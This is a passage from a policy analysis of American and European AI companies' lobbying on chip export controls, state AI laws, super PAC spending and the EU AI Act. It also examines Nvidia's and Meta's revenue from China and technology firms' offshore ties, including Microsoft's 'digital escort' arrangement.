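The companies agreed more about security. OpenAI asked for classified threat intelligence, faster security clearances and federal money for custom models trained on classified data. Anthropic (2025) asked for permanent channels to the intelligence agencies, faster clearances and new security standards for the computer clusters that train models. It also wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to keep the AI Safety Institute, the federal office that had begun such testing. Google suggested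 more sharing of threat information and joint work with the national laboratories. Part of this was salesmanship, since OpenAI would have earned money from the custom models and all three urged federal agencies to buy AI faster.

The companies disagreed about chip controls. In its last weeks, the Biden administration had published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers and capped the number of advanced chips many of them could buy. Google complained that the rule burdened American cloud providers and asked for "balanced" controls, but supported more resources for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces them. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers, move many more countries into the top one and remove the caps on those countries. It also suggested tightening the controls on China to cover more of the chips used to run models at large scale, along with components for making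 advanced chips.

Anthropic wanted tighter rules in several places at once. It asked the government to:

- control the H20, a chip that Nvidia had introduced for sale to China;
- require countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips;
- lower the threshold of 1,700 H100 chips, worth about $40 million, below which buyers in middle-tier countries needed no license;
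- restrict exports of certain model weights.

Most of these positions match what each company sells. Google rents out computing power around the world and opposed limits on it. Meta gives its models away and opposed limits on that. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not sell chips, proposed tighter chip controls that would have cost Nvidia sales. Their proposals may still have been right, but they are weak evidence of what either company would give up for its country. The clearest exception is Anthropic's statement that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence showed that AI posed critical security risks. Anthropic would have borne the cost of that testing along with its competitors. It also did not ask Washington to override state laws.

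Anthropic's case for more electricity fits the link premise less well. The company wanted 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and warned that without enough energy American developers might have to move operations overseas, possibly to authoritarian countries that were already courting them. That is a sensible argument for building power stations, but it also implies that a company could take its lead abroad for cheap electricity.

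### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law aimed at AI, including rules on automated decisions, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The ban went further than OpenAI, Google or TechNet had asked, because their requests concerned frontier models. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, an instance of what Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice."

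Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it too blunt and proposing a national transparency standard instead. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, sponsored an amendment to remove the ban. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Senators of both parties evidently wanted to keep their states' existing laws, whatever the general merits of the China argument.

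The White House tried a weaker version three weeks later. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, while promising not to interfere with "prudent" ones. Anthropic welcomed much of the plan but said the country still needed strict export controls and transparency standards. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, praised the plan in a sponsored interview, Axios' *Inside the AI race*, and complained that states had introduced about 1,100 AI bills in 2025, which would create a patchwork that companies would struggle to follow. The number overstates the problem, because legislatures pass only a small fraction of bills. The complaint itself has more merit, since a developer that releases one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state.

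Republican leaders failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill late in 2025. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its submission that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

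The White House also pressed individual legislators, urging Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia then won a state Senate race while campaigning against AI companies' political money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

By December 2026, the leading proposals in Congress favored regulating frontier AI. Transformer reported that month on three major bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

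### Leading the Future

Eight weeks after the Senate vote, some of the industry's richest investors started a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network, Leading the Future, began with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to help friendly candidates in both parties and to oppose policies that would stifle innovation or help China lead in AI. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws.

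The founders of the first AI super PAC copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) describes how the crypto industry's committee, Fairshake, spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, which taught other candidates to be careful. Piper thought the method would fail for AI because few voters care about crypto regulation, while a growing number care about AI.

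By April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, attributes $75.1 million to the network's committees in a count from around June. Pledges may explain some of the difference. The network also has an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors.

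The network did not always tell voters that its subject was AI. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, its Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a congressional candidate. The advertisement praised Gober's support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). It used rivalry with China as a campaign slogan and did not present any regulation that voters could assess. Gober won the nomination.

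The main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million.

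Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore got rid of a legislator it disliked without getting one who agreed with it. The side that spent more money lost. A critic quoted by Axios thought the group didn't celebrate because it knew it had not caused the defeat.

Public First also depends on an AI company. WYSU (2026) reported that in February Anthropic promised $20 million to a related non-profit, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines." Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, but Amodei personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. In New York, investors in one frontier developer were therefore fighting a network that a competing developer's chief executive had helped to fund, and neither side could claim to speak for American AI as a whole.

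In the November general election, both networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated a week before the vote that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost.

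Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also concluded that the pro-AI groups had struggled to turn money into victories. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, so Republican defeats are weak evidence about the effect of AI money. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

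### The European version

In Europe, the rival was the United States at least as much as China. Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, and it quickly became France's best hope of having its own frontier AI developer. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties on makers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper, which Reuters obtained, proposing codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and lobbied on the act.

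The French government got part of what it wanted. The compromise of December 2023 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks and report serious incidents. Openly released models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they are in that top group, which suited Mistral's early models. A few days later, President Macron still complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

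On 26 February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would sell Mistral's new flagship model through its Azure cloud and invest €15 million in the startup. Mistral did not release the model's weights. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, said the talk of European champions now looked like a front for lobbying by American technology companies.

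That accusation goes beyond the evidence. The €15 million was small beside the €385 million that Mistral had raised in December, and a young company without large data centres has to sell through another company's cloud. Britain's competition authority decided in May that the deal did not qualify for a merger investigation. The December funding round is more awkward for Mistral's supporters, because Andreessen Horowitz led it. The American firm, which later funded Leading the Future, had become an important investor in the company France was fighting for.

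Mistral's ownership has since become more European. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, became its largest shareholder in September 2025. Even so, Mistral signed NVIDIA's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that open models can extend America's technological lead. Mistral's commercial interest in open models apparently mattered more to it than the letter's promotion of American leadership.

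Mistral was also among more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, whose chief executives wrote to the European Commission in July 2025. They asked it to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years, for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The group behind the letter called itself the EU AI Champions Initiative. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. A week after the letter, Mistral said it would sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed too, while Meta refused. A company can ask for a delay while preparing to comply, but Mistral's quick decision to sign suggests that it could tolerate the rules.

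A year later the companies got much of the delay they wanted, but only for high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the main high-risk duties were due. According to the National Law Review, it postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready, so the champions' letter was at most one cause. The amendment did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which the French government had resisted in 2023. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of such models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported.

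### Agreed limits and an antitrust waiver

By the second half of 2026, the large American developers no longer shared one position. Meta stayed closest to the race argument. When it released a new series of open models in August, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that American developers face disadvantages against Chinese rivals, including over training data, and that policy should reduce these disadvantages. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's renewed interest in open models might also be an attempt to regain momentum, because its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

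OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, went further on 30 November, proposing that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures on that measure and an offer to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game.

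Brockman is thus proposing limits on AI while helping to pay for a campaign against state laws that regulate it. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the proposal relies on an agreement among developers, while Leading the Future opposes rules written by state legislators. The proposal is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's argument of March 2025. If any delay to American developers helps China, an agreement among American developers would help China too, unless Chinese developers joined it. Altman and Brockman evidently now think some delays are worth the risk. OpenAI has not yet held back a model under such an agreement, so the proposal is weaker evidence than a cancelled release would be.

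The Associated Press reported in September that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could hold talks about safety, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Facebook had once warned that antitrust action would strengthen Chinese companies, whereas Amodei wanted relief from antitrust law partly so that developers could be more careful. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators on what competitors may discuss.

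## How much the firms depend on foreign revenue

Nvidia and Meta both earn billions of dollars a year from Chinese customers. The United States restricts what Nvidia may sell in China, and China blocks Facebook and Instagram, Meta's main services. The size of each company's Chinese business suggests how much it could lose in a dispute between the two governments. The reported size depends on how the company counts.

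### How companies count foreign sales

Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a Taiwanese server maker. The buyer pays through an office in Singapore and delivers the servers to a data centre in Texas, where an American cloud company rents them to a developer in Beijing. The sale counts as Singaporean by billing address, Taiwanese by the customer's headquarters, American by delivery and arguably Chinese by end use. American accounting rules let a company choose its basis for reporting revenue by country but require it to disclose that basis.

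In late 2025, Nvidia began assigning revenue to countries by customers' headquarters instead of billing address, saying that this gave a better picture of its business. The change raised its Chinese revenue for the year to January 2025 from $17.1 billion, or 13 percent of the total, to $25.0 billion, or 19 percent.

The figures below group revenue by where customers are headquartered. They come from *Segment Information*, a note to NVIDIA's annual accounts, and from NVIDIA's (2026) report for the quarter to July 2026.

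| Period | Total revenue | All customers outside the US | Taiwan | China, including Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9bn | 48% | $14.9bn (24%) | $12.3bn (20%) |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5bn | 41% | $23.6bn (18%) | $25.0bn (19%) |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9bn | 31% | $42.3bn (20%) | $19.7bn (9%) |
| Half-year to July 2026 | $177.8bn | 30% | $39.0bn (22%) | $12.4bn (7%) |

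Even these figures probably overstate the foreign share of Nvidia's revenue. The company estimates that 76 percent of the data-centre revenue it recorded under Taiwan in the year to January 2026 came from end customers in the United States and Europe. If all of those customers were American, and all the revenue recorded under Taiwan came from data centres, the foreign share for that year would fall from 31 percent to about 16 percent.

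The figure for China could be too high or too low. It includes sales to a Hong Kong server maker that delivers to American buyers, but leaves out sales to an American cloud company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese developers. By any of these measures, Nvidia now depends less on China than on its largest customers. One direct customer accounted for 22 percent of revenue in the year to January 2026, and another for 14 percent.

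### Chips designed for China

When the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia responded with slower versions, the A800 and H800, that stayed below the limits. Washington tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply. The H20 is far slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory makes it useful for running a trained model. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20 too.

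A numerical limit encourages companies to design products that fit under it, and Nvidia could sell these chips legally. But the government tightened the rules twice after seeing Nvidia's designs, so it evidently did not think the modified chips were harmless.

Beijing also objected to these chips, but because they were degraded. Chinese antitrust regulators had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, on certain terms. They have since reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke those terms by selling degraded products in China, according to a summary in Game Industry Library's *NVIDIA 10-K FY2025* (2026). Nvidia therefore faces possible penalties in China for obeying American law, which it had no choice but to do.

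The April 2025 rule quickly reduced Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers. Customers with headquarters in China bought $9.7 billion of its products in the quarter to April, 22 percent of its revenue, and $4.0 billion, or 9 percent, in the next quarter. Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.

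Nvidia's pay plan suggests how much revenue the company expected to lose. The plan automatically lowered the revenue target for executives' top bonuses from $190 billion to $160 billion because of the H20 export controls, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reports $215.9 Billion in FY 2026 Revenue* (2026). Revenue reached $215.9 billion, above even the original target, as American demand more than made up for the lost Chinese sales.

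### The 15 and 25 percent deals

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied at length for permission to sell in China. In August 2025 the Trump administration granted licenses to ship the H20 to certain Chinese customers, and wanted 15 percent of the revenue in return. In October, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

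Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would consider license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, with conditions on security and supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia received a license for small amounts the following month.

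The government collects the 25 percent as a tariff, which Nvidia pays when each H200 enters the United States for a required inspection before going to China. The government probably taxes the chips as imports because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

The Washington Examiner opinion column *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security* attacks the December decision. It cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the H20 performs 75 percent worse than the H200, which would make the H200 four times as powerful. It also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the H200 is nearly six times as powerful.

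According to the column, on the day Trump approved the sales, his Justice Department announced arrests for smuggling H200s and called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority." Two Republican senators also criticised the decision. Josh Hawley wanted to reduce China's access to American hardware, and Lindsey Graham promised to oppose the sales if they would speed up China's military development.

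The payment makes the link premise literally true for a quarter of each sale, since that money goes to the US Treasury. But it does not change what the buyer can do with the chip, so any danger the H200 poses to American security is the same with or without the charge. The charge also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales, which is awkward because it must also judge whether they are safe.

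### What China bought

China bought very little under either deal. Nvidia earned about $60 million from the licensed H20 sales, and 15 percent of that would be $9 million. In November 2025 the company said its data-centre chip sales to China had been essentially nil in the previous quarter, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Nvidia did not receive large H20 orders because of geopolitical problems and growing competition in China, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, a software company.

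The H200 did slightly better, but the Chinese government restricted purchases, and by July 2026 Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what its licenses allowed. It took a $0.4 billion charge for H200s that it had made or ordered and could not sell. Its H200 shipments came to less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, or less than $890 million. A 25 percent payment on that would be at most about $220 million.

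These sales are hard to reconcile with the $7.9 billion that Nvidia recorded from customers with headquarters in China in the same quarter. Subtracting the H200s leaves about $7 billion. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from Edge Computing, the segment that includes gaming chips and workstations, was $7.2 billion, and Chinese customers can't have bought nearly all of that. Much of the $7 billion was probably networking equipment, which is part of data-centre revenue, or systems that China-based companies received or resold outside China. Nvidia does not break the figure down.

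The same ambiguity affects the company's forecasts. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China. That would be a record, so Nvidia can evidently grow without selling AI chips there. But the assumption covers only one type of product, and Nvidia will still earn money from Chinese customers.

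Lawful sales also understate how many Nvidia chips have reached China. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes people are smuggling them in (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

### What Nvidia keeps from a $100 sale

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter to October 2026, so products it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to make and deliver, on average.

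| | Ordinary sale | With a 15% payment | With a 25% payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of the product | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Payment to the US government | $0 | $15 | $25 |
| Left for Nvidia | $75 | $60 | $50 |

A tariff of a quarter of the price therefore takes a third of the gross profit. This assumes that Nvidia pays the whole tariff, and the company says it has been unable to pass any of it on to its Chinese customers. It also assumes that the H200 earns Nvidia's average margin, since Nvidia does not disclose the chip's own margin. At the 71 to 72 percent margin that Nvidia forecast for the following quarter, it would keep $46 or $47 of each $100 in sales after the tariff.

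Fifty dollars is still a large profit, because one more sale would hardly raise Nvidia's spending on research and development or on sales and administration. In the half-year to July 2026, those came to $7.50 and $1.50 for every $100 of revenue. Even after the charge, Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to sell in China.

If the factories are full, however, a chip that earns $50 in China may use parts that could have gone into a chip that earns $75 from an American customer. Nvidia said in its July report that it faced some supply constraints, but it also had more H200s than it could sell, so this trade-off may not have applied to that chip. Selling at a lower margin makes most sense as an investment in keeping Chinese customers. Huang defends it in broadly this way, but he presents it as an investment for the country.

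### Whether sales keep China dependent

Nvidia's Jensen Huang says licensed chip sales to China preserve American influence, and argues that restrictions could help Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor in AI chips, build a protected market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that the United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China at all. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions.

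Huang's argument makes most sense as a claim about software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, which the company introduced in 2006. More than 7.5 million developers now use CUDA and Nvidia's other tools, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Moving their code to another company's chips takes work. If Chinese developers had to use Huawei's chips, they would write and improve software for those chips. Many of them release their models openly, so people elsewhere might choose Huawei's hardware to run them. Nvidia similarly warns investors that its sales could suffer if open models run mainly on competitors' platforms.

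Beijing's behaviour gives this theory some support. It restricts imports of a chip that Chinese companies want to buy, presumably because it thinks the imports would hold back Chinese chipmakers. It could have other reasons, such as distrust of American hardware or bargaining over trade.

China's restriction is also a serious problem for the American policy, because Washington cannot make Beijing accept the sales it permits. Huang warned that American controls would create a protected market for Huawei, but in 2026 the Chinese government was protecting that market while Washington licensed sales of the H200.

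It is harder to tell whether Nvidia's earlier sales slowed Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia sold $25.0 billion to customers based in China in the year to January 2025, and by November 2025 it was complaining about growing competition there. Chips take years to develop, so Chinese engineers must have designed most of the competing products while Nvidia was still selling in volume. Nvidia's sales did not stop them, though the competitors might have advanced faster if they had received that $25 billion. Huang could also reply that Chinese buyers only began looking seriously for alternatives when the 2022 export controls made Nvidia an unreliable supplier. Nvidia has not sold its best chips freely in China since then, so the effect of selling cannot be separated from the effect of the restrictions using its sales figures.

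The effect of Nvidia's sales in China depends heavily on whether Huawei is limited by demand or by manufacturing capacity. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an Nvidia sale adds to China's computing power without taking business from Huawei. If Huawei has capacity to spare, Nvidia's sales deprive it of revenue and of users who would help find faults in its chips. Figures on Huawei's output and unfilled orders would do more to settle the question than Nvidia's accounts.

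Even if selling Nvidia chips to China slows Huawei, it helps the Chinese AI developers who use them. Huang worries most about Huawei, which competes with Nvidia, while Amodei worries about the Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. Either could be right about the national interest, but each recommends the policy that hurts his own company's Chinese rivals.

Dependence is also useful to the United States only if Washington can threaten to end it. Germany's reliance on Chilean nitrates, one of Ding and Dafoe's examples, was dangerous because Germany used up the nitrates and needed more, whereas chips keep working after the seller stops supplying them. According to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call, Nvidia said that customers were still fully using its installed chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020. If Washington cut off supplies, China would lose future chips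 and support but keep the computing power it had already bought. A company that lobbies against every cut-off also makes the threat less believable.

### Whether sales pay for research

The other half of the defence is that foreign profits pay for research at home. Huang has estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia, according to the same summary. If Nvidia kept half of that as profit, it would have $25 billion, more than the roughly $18.6 billion it spent on research and development in the year to January 2026. A smaller company, or Nvidia itself a few years ago, might well have had to cut research after losing a market of that size.

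Nvidia has far more cash than it spends on research. In the half-year to July 2026 it spent $13.4 billion on research and development, and returned $46.1 billion to shareholders through share repurchases and dividends. In September its board authorised another $150 billion of repurchases, almost twice the $76.7 billion that Nvidia says it had invested in research from its founding up to early 2026. Additional revenue from China would most likely go to shareholders. Many of them are American, so the United States would benefit, but not through the additional research that defenders of sales to China predict.

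Nvidia's research spending rose 62 percent between the first halves of its 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, while revenue from Chinese-based customers fell 9 percent. The boom in American AI spending paid for the increase. If that boom ends, China will matter more to Nvidia's research budget.

### Sales the government approved

Nvidia's licensed sales were legal and the president wanted them, so critics cannot fairly say that Nvidia defied its government. But Nvidia had lobbied for the decision to allow the sales, so its compliance shows little about what it would do if following the government's wishes cost it money.

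Many members of Congress disagreed with the administration. At the December 2026 hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's assurances had helped make the case for selling. He used to say with certainty that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but under questioning that week he could no longer do so, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026).

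A good licensing decision depends on accurate information about the chips and their buyers, and the seller usually has more of it than the licensing office. A company that wanted to serve the national interest would therefore have to volunteer what it knew, including facts that might lead the office to refuse the license.

### Meta's Chinese advertisers

Meta's revenue from China comes from selling advertising to Chinese companies that want customers abroad, such as exporters of consumer goods. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Meta had built an $18 billion business in China. She said Meta's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission from the previous year showed that China was its second-biggest market.

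When an American sees an advertisement from a Chinese clothing company on one of Meta's platforms, the revenue is Chinese by the advertiser's address and American by the viewer's location. An investor worried about Beijing would want the total by advertiser's address, because Meta could lose that revenue if the Chinese government told exporters to advertise elsewhere, or if Washington put high tariffs on the goods they advertise.

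Advertising does not hand a rival any controlled technology, and no American law asks Meta to turn these customers away. The revenue itself is therefore weak evidence against Meta as a national champion. Wynn-Williams's more serious allegations are about what Facebook offered in order to bring its own services to China. Under oath, she told the senators that:

- Facebook worked with the Chinese Communist Party to build and test censorship tools;
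- it deleted the account of a prominent Chinese dissident living in the United States at Beijing's request, then misled Congress about it;
- its executives decided to give the party access to user data, including Americans' data;
- from 2015 it briefed Chinese officials on new technologies, including AI, with the aim of helping China outcompete American companies.

She also quoted internal documents in which Facebook pitched itself as a way to help China "increase global influence and promote the China Dream." She said the secret effort to enter the Chinese market was called Project Aldrin.

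Meta called the whistleblower's testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims." It said that Zuckerberg had been open about wanting to offer services in China, that the press had reported the details for a decade, and that "we do not operate our services in China today" (Ortutay 2025, *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*).

Meta's and Wynn-Williams's accounts of revenue conflict less than they seem to. Chinese people cannot ordinarily use Facebook, as Meta says, and Chinese companies pay Meta a great deal of money, as Wynn-Williams says. The company has relied on a similar distinction before. In *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Senator Dick Durbin recalls that Facebook once declined to testify on human rights because it had "no business operations in China." Even if Meta offers no services in China, questions remain about its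 advertising and what Facebook offered in negotiations.

Wynn-Williams's allegations vary in strength. She worked at Facebook from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, so she could have first-hand knowledge of the censorship tools and the early briefings, and she said she had documents. She also had a dispute with the company and a bestselling book to promote. Meta had obtained an arbitrator's order against her under a non-disparagement agreement, but such an order does not settle whether her allegations are true.

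Her claims about later events are weaker. She drew "a straight line" from the briefings to China's military use of Meta's Llama model, and said Llama had contributed significantly to DeepSeek. But Meta released Llama openly years after she left, and Chinese developers could have used it without any briefing. The open release therefore explains their use of Llama better than Project Aldrin does.

Her testimony about user data mostly describes plans. She said Meta built a cable connection between the United States and China despite warnings that it could expose Americans' messages, and that only Congress's intervention kept China from gaining access through it.

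If the testimony about the censorship tools and the briefings is accurate, Facebook offered concessions to a rival government for access to its market, which counts clearly against the link premise. American policy was friendlier to business with China then, and many companies were trying to expand there, so the same conduct would be worse today. But within a year or so of Wynn-Williams's departure, Zuckerberg brought notes to the Senate that presented Facebook as America's defence against Chinese companies. Senator Richard Blumenthal linked the two at the 2025 hearing, complaining that Meta had spent millions of dollars arguing that antitrust and AI rules would harm national security.

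## What the firms do offshore

A government can hurt a foreign company by barring it from the domestic market. If the company has staff, factories or servers in the country, the government can also question employees, shut plants or demand data. Leverage is the power to make a company act by threatening something it cannot quickly replace. Offshore work can also expose secrets or train people who later join a competitor, and a company may face one of these dangers without the others.

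### American firms in China and Taiwan

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, at least 18 American technology companies helped Ukraine's government or army, often without charge. SpaceX provided satellite internet, and Microsoft and Cisco helped defend networks. *Which Ties Will Bind* (Bresnick, Luong and Curlee, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what the same companies might lose by helping Taiwan against China.

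The study compared the companies' ties to Russia and China using greenfield investment (money for new or expanded facilities), research centres, data centres, suppliers, venture capital, revenue and staff. Eleven of the 18 had no business in Russia before the invasion. The other seven had little, and all except Cloudflare cut back or left afterwards. These companies therefore lost few sales by helping Ukraine, so their help is weak evidence of what they would do if they stood to lose more.

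Ten of the companies have little or no business in China. Tesla, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft have extensive ties there, and Google, Cisco, Oracle and Cloudflare have lighter ones. Tesla had announced nearly $6.8 billion of greenfield projects in China since 2003, about a third of its worldwide total, and its Shanghai factory built 52 percent of its cars in 2022.

A company can have a large stake in China even if it earns little there. Microsoft earned only 1.8 percent of its 2019 revenue in China, but it put 93 percent of its $2.1 billion in greenfield investment there into research facilities. Researchers at its Beijing laboratory, Microsoft Research Asia, wrote or co-wrote 9.3 percent of the company's AI conference papers.

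Bresnick (2025), in *Big Tech in Taiwan*, repeated the exercise for Taiwan, using job postings to help estimate staff numbers. The study covers 17 companies because Google had bought one of the original 18. Only Google appeared to have a larger presence in Taiwan than in China. It had announced $1.39 billion of projects in Taiwan and was advertising 195 jobs there in June 2025. It had also stopped AI research in China. Apple had put about three times as much greenfield investment into China as into Taiwan, and Microsoft more than seven times as much. About 32 percent of Amazon's suppliers were in China and 1.8 percent in Taiwan.

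These figures are rough. The investment database covers only announced projects, estimates the value of many of them and does not subtract closures. Supplier lists leave out the suppliers' own suppliers. The researchers chose companies that had helped Ukraine, so they did not examine Nvidia or Meta. Neither study predicts what any company would do in a crisis, but Taiwan's government reportedly avoided SpaceX's satellite service because Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and runs Tesla, has so much business in China.

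### Microsoft's digital escorts

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be an American citizen or permanent resident. Microsoft wanted the department's cloud business but relied on engineers in China, India and Europe. *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) revealed that the company had got around the requirement for nearly a decade by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who carried out the foreign engineers' instructions.

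An engineer in China might describe a job, such as updating a firewall or reviewing logs, and send the commands. The escort then copied and pasted them into the government's cloud, according to ProPublica's investigation. The data there was unclassified but included material that directly supports military operations. Some escorts were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage. One escort said that the escorts had to take it on trust that the engineers meant no harm, because they had no real way of checking.

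A former Microsoft employee who worked on the company's cybersecurity strategy told an executive that the idea was too risky. Around 2016, a project manager helping to hire escorts warned Microsoft that the low pay would not attract people able to spot trouble. In response to the investigation, Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that the government had approved the arrangement. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop it, said that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. But audit logs reduce the risk only if the people reading them can recognise a harmful command.

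The claim of approval is partly true. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft submitted in February 2025, which the department's IT agency accepted. In it, Microsoft wrote that escorts would accompany "non-screened personnel" but did not mention that those personnel might be foreigners working abroad. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, blamed officials for not asking the perfect question, but also said Microsoft should admit it did wrong.

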